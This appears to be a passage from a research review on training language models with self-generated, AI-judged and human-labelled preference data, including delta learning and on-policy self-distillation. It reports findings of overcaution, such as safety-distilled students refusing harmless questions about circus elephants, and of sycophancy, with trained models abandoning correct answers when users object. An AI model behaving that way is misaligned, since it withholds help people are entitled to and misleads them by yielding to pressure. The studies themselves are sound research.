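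However, not all of the improvement shows a model exceeding its data. Qwen 3B had about the same average as the starting model, but it was much better at some tasks. It scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the starting model scored 31.2. The trained model scored 42.6 on those problems, which could therefore be ordinary learning from better examples. Qwen 3B was weaker than the starting model on four of the eleven benchmarks. On those four, the trained model gained 7.3 points in instruction following and between 0.2 and 2.1 points on the other three.

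Over a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2.0. The trained model scored 36.1 on this test, three times its starting score and about twice the 17.8 of Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers. The Llama pairs give a clear example in mathematics of a trained model outperforming the one that wrote its chosen answers. On grade-school word problems, training raised the score from 76.0 to 81.5, while the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 75.7.

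The starting model had already learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o. Some of the ability it showed after training on the weak pairs may have come from those answers, so these results don't show that a model could reach the same level with weak data alone.

### Why model size is outside information

These labels take little effort to produce, but they rely on information from outside the two models. Developers know that larger models in a family usually do better because they have tested them on questions with known answers. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on those labels gave a similar average of 62.9.

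A designer who writes opposite prompts has no comparable evidence that the positive prompt produces better answers until someone checks. The recipe also uses two models besides the one being trained, and they may add knowledge that the trained model lacks. Only the heading experiment used data that meets the definition of self-generated, and it measured something a script can count.

### How large the difference should be

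Geng and colleagues repeated the recipe with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Both datasets are past the point where a larger difference helps, which may explain why they tied.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour. Developers take this risk when they use a strong model's second-best answers as the rejected ones.

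Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied how much the two answers in a preference pair should differ in quality when both come from the same model. They drew 200 answers to each question, scored them with an outside reward model, and trained on pairs from different parts of the range. The best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B, training on these pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the average, the win rate fell to 34.6%. Pairing the very best answer with the very worst gave a win rate about three points below the optimum, which Xiao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

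Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the results, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. This partly agrees with the Qwen results. In those, the rejected answer mattered less once the difference in quality was large enough, and the very weak chosen answers from the 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than the size of the difference predicted. The main disagreement is with Geng and colleagues, who found that improving the chosen answers added little once they were as good as the student's.

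### Pairs of wrong answers

An even stranger consequence of the hypothesis is that a model could learn to give right answers from pairs of wrong ones. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, before Geng and colleagues formulated the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B answered questions on four tasks, and the researchers discarded every correct answer. GPT-4o then judged which of two remaining answers was less wrong. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11.

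Training on these pairs increased the share of correct answers by 4.5 percentage points on average. When the model trained only on its own wrong answers, its accuracy on the route problems rose from 14% to between 18% and 29%, depending on how GPT-4o judged the answers. On knowledge puzzles, it rose from 56% to between 58% and 63%. Training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer raised accuracy to 81% on the puzzles, but to only 15% on the route problems. Each test set had about 60 questions or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

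The model could not have done this alone, because the researchers had to know which answers were correct to remove them from the data, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. When Llama 3 8B graded its own wrong answers, its preferences were right between 46% and 65% of the time, depending on the task, even among the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in grade. For GPT-4o, the range was 53% to 80%.

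Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the work to models that reason at length before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and a 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The gains were similar to those from training on pairs generated by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and labelled by checking their final answers. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made it worse, so the result replicates the earlier finding in a new setting.

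Another experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues built four datasets by pairing a single model's answers in every combination of right and wrong. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when right answers were preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9% when both answers were wrong. Preferring wrong answers to right ones raised accuracy at least as much as using two wrong answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer, but it isn't obvious why wrong answers should contain better reasoning than right ones. Almost any training on such pairs may help a little, which a run with random labels would test. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, reversing the labels removed the gains.

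### Adoption, and a side effect

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the method to a family of open models. Imitating one collection of answers no longer improved the reasoning model, but pairing those answers with even worse ones and using the pairs for preference training brought further gains. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, 125,000 of about 260,000 pairs had a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest.

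Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that this stage made the chat model more sycophantic. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly and then objected, for instance with "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%.

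The cause is hard to see in the data. Only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly give in to the user in any of them. The chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did. But Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across fifteen pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Opposite prompts produce the same kind of log-ratio, but for a single answer instead of a behaviour. Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible barely helped.

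Testing the two source models would therefore have revealed the problem, but reading the pairs would not. When the pairs come from opposite prompts, the equivalent test is to measure how often the model gives in to objections under each prompt.

Geng and colleagues saw a related effect on safety. Their best model's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training the model to prefer the 3B answers could have made it less resistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one. The Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts shared by all these datasets are probably part of the cause.

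### A failure with other models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report much worse results. They took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, marking the larger model's answer as chosen. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.8 points, while the replacements lowered it by 0.1 points on average across five pairs of models. The original data also improved each of six other small models, while answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B improved three and harmed three.

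Their explanation is that two fixed sources always differ in style, and the student learns the style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the smaller model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, can identify the chosen one with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 90% and 30%, the accuracy is 80%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. In the real data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone separated the chosen and rejected answers to grade-school math problems almost perfectly. Students also learned to rank the single-pair data correctly far more often than the original data, but didn't improve on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had seen similarly rapid learning when direct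 opposite prompts failed.

This experiment differed from the earlier recipe. Three of the five larger models had 27 or 32 billion parameters, so both answers may often have been much better than the student's, and Geng and colleagues also saw harm in that situation. Most of the students had already finished chat training, which leaves less room for improvement. Even so, a method that depends this much on the choice of models is not yet a reliable way to make a model better than its training data.

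Curci and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing answers from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores. This improved the average result for three of four student models. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, though it gained 3.8 from the judged data. One model given two prompts is also a fixed pair of sources, so the same formula applies. The closest equivalent to a larger pool of models would be a variety of prompts, such as the sixteen pairs of phrases that Yang and colleagues used for harmlessness. Different wordings should average out the quirks of any one prompt, but not a habit, such as apologising, that every request for harmlessness produces.

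## Experiments in which a prompted copy of the model teaches the unprompted one

The experiments described so far trained the model on finished answers. In on-policy self-distillation, a prompted copy of the model corrects the unprompted one token by token. This method uses no rejected answers, so its data are not preference pairs. But the two copies start with the same abilities, which makes it easier to see what the prompt contributes. In mathematics, training mostly helps the model use abilities it already has. With safety policies, the trained model outperformed its prompted teacher in one study and copied the teacher's excessive caution in another.

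### How the teacher corrects the student

The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is usually a frozen copy, meaning that its weights don't change during training. It sees the same question along with some extra text, such as a worked solution or a safety policy. The teacher writes nothing. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the extra text. Training then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing the KL divergence

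Σ q(a) · log( q(a) / p(a) ), summed over all tokens a

where p(a) is the student's probability for token a and q(a) is the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and gives "102" a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives it 95%. The student learns to make "102" more probable, then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Context distillation has the same aim, but here the student is trained on its own answers, including the wrong ones. Song and Zheng point out that the teacher can then guide the student after a mistake that a ready-made answer would never contain.

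If both copies have the same prompt and settings, they start with identical probabilities and the student has nothing to learn. The extra text in the teacher's prompt should therefore be the teacher's only advantage. In several studies, the teacher also uses a reasoning mode, in which a model thinks at length before answering, while the student does not. This makes it harder to tell how much of the teacher's advantage comes from the extra text.

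### What the student cannot copy

A teacher that has read the solution may give advice that the student can't follow without it. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best possible student gives each token the teacher's average probability, taken over all the extra texts that the teacher might have seen at that point. The loss that remains is

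I(A; R | Z)

where A is the teacher's next token, R is the extra text, and Z is the question with the answer so far. This is the information about the extra text that the teacher's choice reveals and the student lacks.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example. A student writes ten random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's answer and recommends that bit at every position, a strategy that would always succeed. But the student doesn't have that bit in advance. Averaged over many answers, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, which is what the student already does, so the student learns nothing.

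By contrast, an instruction such as "be harmless" is the same for every question, so R never varies, the remaining loss is zero, and the student could in principle copy the teacher completely. Because the training target is the prompted model itself, the student can do better than its teacher only if it departs from that target in a useful way.

When the teacher is prompted with a worked solution, much of its advantage can't be copied by the student. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B partway through and had the model finish them. With the correct solution in its prompt, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% without it. For solutions that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%.

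In these experiments, standard training raised the average score on three mathematics contests by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model but only 0.14 for the 8B model. Training only on attempts that reached the right answer raised it by between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every model size, but selecting those attempts requires an answer key, which is an external signal.

### A worked solution to the wrong problem

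The teacher may not need the solution to the problem being solved. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (August 2026) replaced that solution with a worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher that it was not a hint. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 30 problems from each of three contests, with 48 answers per problem.

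On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the untrained 8B model answered correctly 28.5% of the time. Training with the matching solution raised this to 45.0%, and training with the unrelated one raised it to 55.8%. Training with the unrelated solution also gave scores about ten points higher on the other two contests. For the smaller models, the two kinds of solution usually gave similar results.

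Not every text worked. The table shows how the 4B model scored on the same contest after training with different texts.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.2% |
| None, only the problem | 1.2% |
| The final answer | 18.7% |
| The matching solution | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
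| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |

Giving the teacher a substantial piece of mathematical writing seems to put it in a useful state, even if the writing is irrelevant or wrong. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from this change in the teacher's behaviour, not from the information in the solution. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

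The collapse in the run with only the problem is puzzling, since the teacher and student should have been almost identical. The cause may be the method's cap on each token's contribution to the loss, usually set at 0.05. Hossain and colleagues prove that when a token reaches the cap, training lowers its probability, even though the teacher assigns it a higher one. Ichihara and colleagues list a cap of one millionth for the 4B model and one ten-millionth for the 8B model. If their cap works the same way, a token in the 4B run reaches it as soon as the teacher's probability is about 0.0001 percentage points above the student's. Tiny differences would then grow instead of shrinking. The two larger students would also not have been simply learning to imitate their teachers, which would make the advantage of the unrelated solution hard to interpret.

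The 1.7B model had the usual cap, but its teacher was in reasoning mode and the student was not. Training with only the problem raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 49.9% to 54.5%, and training with either kind of solution raised it to about 55.4%. Most of the gain on this contest therefore didn't depend on the solutions.

### Drawing out existing ability

An average score can rise because a model solves new problems or because it becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. Pass@12, the share of problems for which at least one of twelve answers is right, helps distinguish the two. For the 1.7B model, training with unrelated solutions barely changed pass@12 on AIME 2024, from 76.7% to 75.8%, and lowered it on AIME 2025.

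Results for individual problems show the same pattern. Training added an average of 0.14 correct answers per problem on the 22 problems that the untrained 1.7B model had never solved in 48 attempts, and about five per problem on those it had solved 13 to 24 times. As with sharpening, the model became better at finding answers it already sometimes gave.

The 8B model is an apparent exception, since its Pass@12 on AIME 2024 rose from 58.3% to 80.0% with unrelated solutions. But Ichihara and colleagues trained and tested it with its reasoning mode off. *RLCSD* reports that with the mode on, the untrained model answers 74.2% of the same contest's problems correctly on average. Training therefore recovered part of an ability the model already had when its reasoning mode was on.

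These contests can't show whether the student is better than its prompted teacher, because the teacher has the solution in its prompt and could copy the answer.

### How much the text adds

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) measures the contribution of the extra text more precisely, using six versions of it for each of 5,319 problems. All six versions for a problem gave the same answer, but their average length ranged from 13 to 4,916 tokens. The teacher was in reasoning mode, as in the 1.7B experiment above.

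With no extra text, training improved Qwen3-1.7B by 1.8 points on new problems. The gain was 3.1 points with a polished solution, 2.4 with the full reasoning behind the solution, and 1.7 with another problem's answer. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no extra text was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six versions. In two further runs, replacing the right text with text of the same length about another problem lowered the result by about two points. This conflicts with the August finding that unrelated solutions worked, although effects of this size could easily vary between runs.

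What the student wrote during training mattered more. When it wrote long reasoning instead of short direct answers, the same texts made it worse than the untrained model in both model families that Zhang and colleagues tested.

A short hint can be as useful as a full solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, described how to look at the problem, or gave its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B model, but the full solution did slightly better for the 1.7B model. These scores come from the best of eight checkpoints for each contest, and a much larger model wrote the hints after reading the solutions. At every model size, the full solution changed the teacher's probabilities most, so a designer can't choose a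 prompt just by how strongly it affects the model.

### Mostly a change of style

Showing the teacher a solution largely changes its style. *RLCSD* found that a solution changed the log-probability of style tokens, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", by an average of 0.263, compared with 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. A model that has read the solution writes briskly and hesitates less. Students trained by such a teacher wrote shorter and shorter answers, and some training runs became unstable.

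The proposed remedy resembles opposite prompts. The teacher scores each token once with a correct solution in its prompt and again with incorrect ones, which the prompt also presents as correct. The signal is the difference

log P(token | correct solution) − log P(token | incorrect solution)

This is the same log-ratio as for opposite prompts, calculated one token at a time. Both prompts make the model brisk, so much of the briskness cancels and the signal depends more on the mathematics.

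The researchers combined this signal with reinforcement learning from an answer checker. The average score on three mathematics tests rose by 4.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.9 for the 4B model, 2.5 for the 8B model and 1.8 for Olmo-3-7B. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 8.1 to 12.9 points. The checker alone accounted for much of the improvement. For the 8B model, it raised the mathematics average from 76.6% to 78.6%, and the signal added only another half point. The signal contributed more on the puzzles, adding 3.3 to 7.4 points to the checker's gains.

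A separate test on the 4B model removed only the incorrect solutions. The mathematics average fell from 78.4% to 74.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 75.5%. This supports the theory that effects shared by two prompts cancel out. However, the checker still determined whether each answer became more or less likely, and the contrast only adjusted the size of the change for each token. The cancellation may also be less complete with prompts for good and bad behaviour, because the two prompts can change the model's tone in different ways.

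### Extra text that the model writes itself

In the studies described so far, the solutions came from outside the model. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) instead had Google's Gemma 4 models write their own, given only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer. It then solved the question again without seeing its earlier work, and once more after paraphrasing the question. The researchers kept the question only if all three answers agreed and the student didn't already give that answer every time. The teacher received the reasoning and answer as its extra text. The teacher was a running average of the student, so it improved as well.

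With its reasoning mode off, the smaller Gemma model improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Training it to imitate the same self-written answers gave only 38.3%. The trained model still scored far below the untrained model with reasoning mode on, which reached 69.9%. In that mode, training added 1.2 points on MMLU but 8.2 on grade-school word problems.

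Text about the right question was essential here. The MMLU score after training was 40.6% without any extra text and 40.2% with text about a different question on the same topic.

Sick and colleagues switched off the filters and replaced three quarters of the self-written answers with wrong ones, which did surprisingly little damage. The trained model scored 40.8%, compared with 42.7% without the replacements. Training the model to imitate the answers instead reduced its score to 33.1%. A model can therefore be more accurate than the answers in its training data if those answers only guide the teacher. The 40.8% is about the same as the score without any extra text, which suggests that the bad text had little effect on the student and that the student learned little from the good text. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify existing knowledge, and that an error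 the model makes consistently will pass the filters.

How far the model moves during training depends more on the kind of text the prompted copy sees than on who wrote it. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with solutions, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B with an answer checker, and Qwen2.5-7B without one each wrote all three kinds of text. Changing the kind of text typically changed the per-token distance from the original model by a factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing the writer.

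On one set of logic problems, models trained on solutions from different authors still differed in accuracy by up to 42 points. The two kinds of self-written text usually moved the model in the most similar directions. The author's traits may therefore persist after training, although the larger model's text also differed in how the researchers prompted it and selected its output. Average accuracy on older tasks fell in most runs, but never by more than 3 points.

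### Safety policies as the extra text

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, which isn't usually true of good behaviour, so we can only infer that the results apply to values. A few studies tested this more directly by giving the teacher safety instructions, though refusing harmful requests is only a small part of what designers want.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the trained model with the same model prompted with the policy. A stronger model used the policy to write harmful requests, and the researchers kept those on which the policy changed the student's behaviour most. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers on four tests and a score for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

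| Model | Unsafe answers: untrained | Unsafe: prompted | Unsafe: trained | Harmless requests: untrained | Harmless: prompted | Harmless: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 92.0 | 68.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 94.4 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 96.4 | 82.4 | 90.4 |

The trained model was safer at every size than the prompted model, which was its training target, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. At 7B, the prompted model already gave unsafe answers to plainly harmful requests less than 0.5% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement at that size came on two sets of jailbreaks, where unsafe answers fell from 33% to 12% and from 43% to 15%. The trained model may have learned to refuse from cases where the prompt worked well, then also refused in cases where it didn't. It was also trained only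 on harmful requests, so the policy had less chance to make it refuse harmless ones.

A student can also inherit its teacher's faults. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, with a written safety constitution in its prompt. The constitution made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and the student's answers changed in the same way. On one benchmark, the student won 65% of judged comparisons with the untrained model on safety but only 25% on helpfulness, where 50% would be a tie. When asked how circuses train elephants, the untrained model described and criticised the methods, while the student said it couldn't help.

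Wu and colleagues might have missed such a change because they measured refusals and scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, but not whether the answers became curt. *EOPSA* (2026) also reports that refusal guidelines cause strong shifts in style, which dilute the safety signal. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by first retraining the teacher on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers.

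The line between style and substance is less clear in safety than in mathematics. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a safety prompt's influence peaks within the first ten tokens of an answer, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". These words would be mere style in a mathematics solution, but here they largely determine whether the model complies. The researchers also tested three safety prompts, which turned between 9% and 78% of the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. The more effective the prompt, the less harmful the student became. A designer can run this test before training, but needs a reliable way to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

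A prompt can also be effective at teaching the student the wrong behaviour. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) warns that if the teacher's extra text misinterprets a situation, the student may learn the wrong safety boundary. For example, if the text led the teacher to treat ordinary questions about medicine doses as attempted poisoning, every correction would push the student towards refusing to answer them.

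## Comparisons with human-labelled and AI-judged data

With small models, labelling by prompt worked much better than AI judging, but most of this advantage disappeared when the judge had 30 billion parameters. Human labels are most valuable where a model is consistently wrong, because more of its own data would only repeat the error. But people also make mistakes, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily worse.

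No study seems to have trained one current model on all three kinds of data, so we have to compare them two at a time.

### How the three kinds of data differ

Labels from prompts cost nothing once the model has written the answers. AI judging costs a little more. Having GPT-4o judge the Tülu 3 data, which Geng and colleagues matched with weak pairs, cost roughly $10,000, or less than 4 cents per question. Even so, the price can matter. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese dataset from almost 79,000 questions but, to save money, had GPT-4 judge answers only to the 27,715 questions that GPT-4 had written.

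Human labels take far more work. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs and had three to five people judge each one. Over 6,400 people gave more than 120,000 judgments, each with a short written reason.

In the table, the accuracy figures for LLaMA-7B come from Yang and colleagues, who treated the judgments of a reward model trained on human labels as correct. The agreement figures come from Jin and colleagues.

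| | Labelled by prompt | AI-judged | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | LLaMA-7B: 54% for harmlessness, 68% for helpfulness | LLaMA-7B: 44% and 56%. GPT-4 and similar judges agree with people on 74–90% of pairs | People agree with each other on 77–80% of pairs |
| Cost of labels | None | About 4 cents per question for Tülu 3 | Three to five people per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference |
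| Coverage | Qualities that the prompts bring out | Qualities that the judge recognises | Qualities that the raters recognise, in subjects they understand |
| Diversity of answers | One model | As many as 65 models in *TaP* | 17 models in HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Typical errors | Side effects of the prompts, and mistakes that appear in both answers | Mistakes that many judges share | Haste, a preference for length, lack of expertise, personal taste |

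No labelling method guarantees a good range of questions. Jin and colleagues note that models often produce similar questions when told to invent some, so they had theirs work through 724 university subjects. The answers in AI-judged data don't have to come from many models. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the answers for both methods, and opposite prompts gave answers as varied as a neutral prompt did. In samples of the harmlessness data, about 95% of three-word phrases were distinct with either kind of prompt.

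### Replacing human labels with AI labels

In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI labels but kept human labels for helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both, and about as helpful. But the new models had also been trained first on their own revised answers, so the labels were not the only difference.

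*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), from researchers at Google, made a cleaner comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. People liked summaries from a model trained on AI labels about as much as those from a model trained on human labels. The model that produced the AI labels was usually much larger than the one being trained, so this mostly shows that a strong model's labels can replace human ones. But training also improved the model when the labelling model was no larger than the one being trained.

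Yang and colleagues compared preference data labelled by an AI judge with data generated from opposite prompts. When LLaMA-7B made both datasets, human raters preferred the model trained on the opposite-prompt data. It scored 5.62 for harmlessness, 5.88 for helpfulness and 5.97 for story outlines, where 4.5 is a tie. When LLaMA-30B made both datasets, the scores fell to 4.71, 4.51 and 4.76, all close to a tie. GPT-4 preferred the outlines from the AI-judged version in 64% of comparisons, while people leaned slightly the other way. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 59% of individual outlines, so the winner can depend on who is judging when models are this close.

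Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the small judge's systematic errors is that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may sometimes pick the worse one because it associates that answer with the word "harmful". Larger judges with worked examples in their prompts did better. On the same 2,000 human-labelled pairs, worked examples raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on LLaMA-30B's harmlessness labels from 45.7% to 57.0%.

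The more accurate labels still did not produce a good chatbot. GPT-4 judged the new chatbot less harmful than the one trained on opposite prompts in 58% of comparisons, but more helpful in only 43%. The new chatbot gave almost everyone the same empty apology. When a user said they had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it replied that it was sorry and wasn't sure how to help. The worked examples dealt only with harmlessness, which probably led the judge that labelled the data to give less weight to helpfulness.

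### Recent human datasets

Several widely used datasets have no human labels. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, uses GPT-4 to judge answers from many models. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such data. They cite its score of 86.0% on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. The best reward models score above 95%. But they also argue that RewardBench is no longer a fair test. In its mathematics questions, for example, correct answers are in a box and incorrect ones follow a heading, so a model can score well by learning the format. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current judges.

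In their own dataset, people who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software. The judges could search the internet but not use language models.

Wang and colleagues compared datasets by training reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used two harder tests in which a reward model has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

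Training on the full human dataset gave 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. INF-ORM-Preference, which combines human-labelled and AI-judged data, gave 76.3% and 66.9%. Skywork-Preference, a similar mixture, gave 73.6% and 64.9%. An earlier human dataset of 9,125 pairs also beat both mixtures. The paper's headline figures of 82.4% and 73.7% are higher because they come from two different subsets of the new data, each the best on one test. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the human labels may not be the reason for the two-point lead over INF-ORM-Preference.

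The raters' instructions made a large difference. Wang and colleagues asked them to consider whether code was readable and had enough comments, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these code labels scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts. A designer who checked a model's choices against these labels could wrongly count it as an error when the model chose working code over tidy code.

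### What a small share of human labels adds

Yang and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the self-generated or AI-judged data from LLaMA-7B with human-labelled pairs. This greatly reduced the advantage of opposite prompts over AI judging.

GPT-4 had preferred the chatbot trained on opposite prompts in 85% of comparisons on harmlessness and 85% on helpfulness. With the human pairs included, those figures fell to 69% and 56%. Some narrowing was inevitable because the two chatbots now shared a fifth of their data. Yang and colleagues did not compare either chatbot with its earlier version, so we can't tell how much each one improved.

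The accuracy of the labels suggests why AI judging had more to gain from added human labels than opposite prompts did. If the human labels are all correct, adding them raises the accuracy of the AI-judged harmlessness data from 44% to 55%, so most of the labels are then correct. More AI-judged pairs would have left the accuracy at 44% and reinforced the model's error. Most of the labels from opposite prompts were already correct, and adding the human labels raises their accuracy from 54% to 63%.

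A small share of human labels can therefore correct a consistent error, which more synthetic data can't do. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge's bias as any difference between its probability of preferring an answer and people's. A few pairs labelled by both people and the judge are enough to estimate that difference. Suppose the judge prefers the more formal answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs, while people who label a random 1,000 of them prefer it in 55%. The developer can then correct for the judge's bias toward formal answers across the whole dataset.

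Developers can do better than choosing pairs at random. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had Qwen3-4B predict which of two answers each of many people would prefer. Let p be its probability for one of the answers, and let μ be the average probability that three much larger models give the same answer. The method estimates the error in Qwen3-4B's prediction as

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

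If Qwen3-4B predicts 90% and the larger models predict 30%, the estimated error is 0.57. If they also predict 90%, it is 0.09. If Qwen3-4B predicts 50%, it is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. The method therefore sends a person the pairs on which the small model seems to be confidently wrong, which matter more than those on which it is merely unsure. It also prioritizes people whose preferences the model predicts badly and any group the designer chooses.

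Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO, using its own predictions as labels for the remaining pairs. With human labels on 20% of the pairs, training achieved 75–86% of the improvement that came from replacing all the model's labels with correct ones. The improvement was in predicting preferences, not in writing better answers. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences of invented people, so labels from real raters, who are less consistent, might help less. If the larger models share the small model's mistake on a pair, the method will not send that pair to a human.

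*CropReward* (2026) instead uses AI judges to decide how many people should label each pair. People chose the better of two crops of a photograph. When five AI judges agreed, two people labelled the pair. When the judges were split, four or six did, and an extra person reviewed any pair on which the people disagreed. The final labels all came from people, who did not see the AI votes. This protects against errors that all five judges share, but it takes a lot of labour. Twenty graduate students labelled 106,995 pairs, an average of more than 10,000 judgments each.

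Other datasets mix human and AI judgment. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could consult a search engine and leading language models, which should help them catch factual errors they would otherwise miss. But a rater who accepts a model's verdict adds little information beyond what the model provided. The researchers also discarded pairs that a rater couldn't decide, so the data excludes the hardest comparisons.

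### When experts write the answers

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did almost the opposite of using self-generated data. They wanted a model to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year looking for questions that existing models answered badly and preparing better answers. The resulting dataset has 2,782 answers for the model to imitate and 5,386 preference pairs. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the chosen answer and a model wrote the rejected one.

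The experts had to decide what the framework means for each question, such as when to say that scholars disagree and when to give a firm answer. With opposite prompts, the model has to make these decisions. Some of the "expert-written" answers may have started as a model's draft, since the category includes answers that an expert lightly edited. A language model also corrected the grammar and style of all the expert-written answers.

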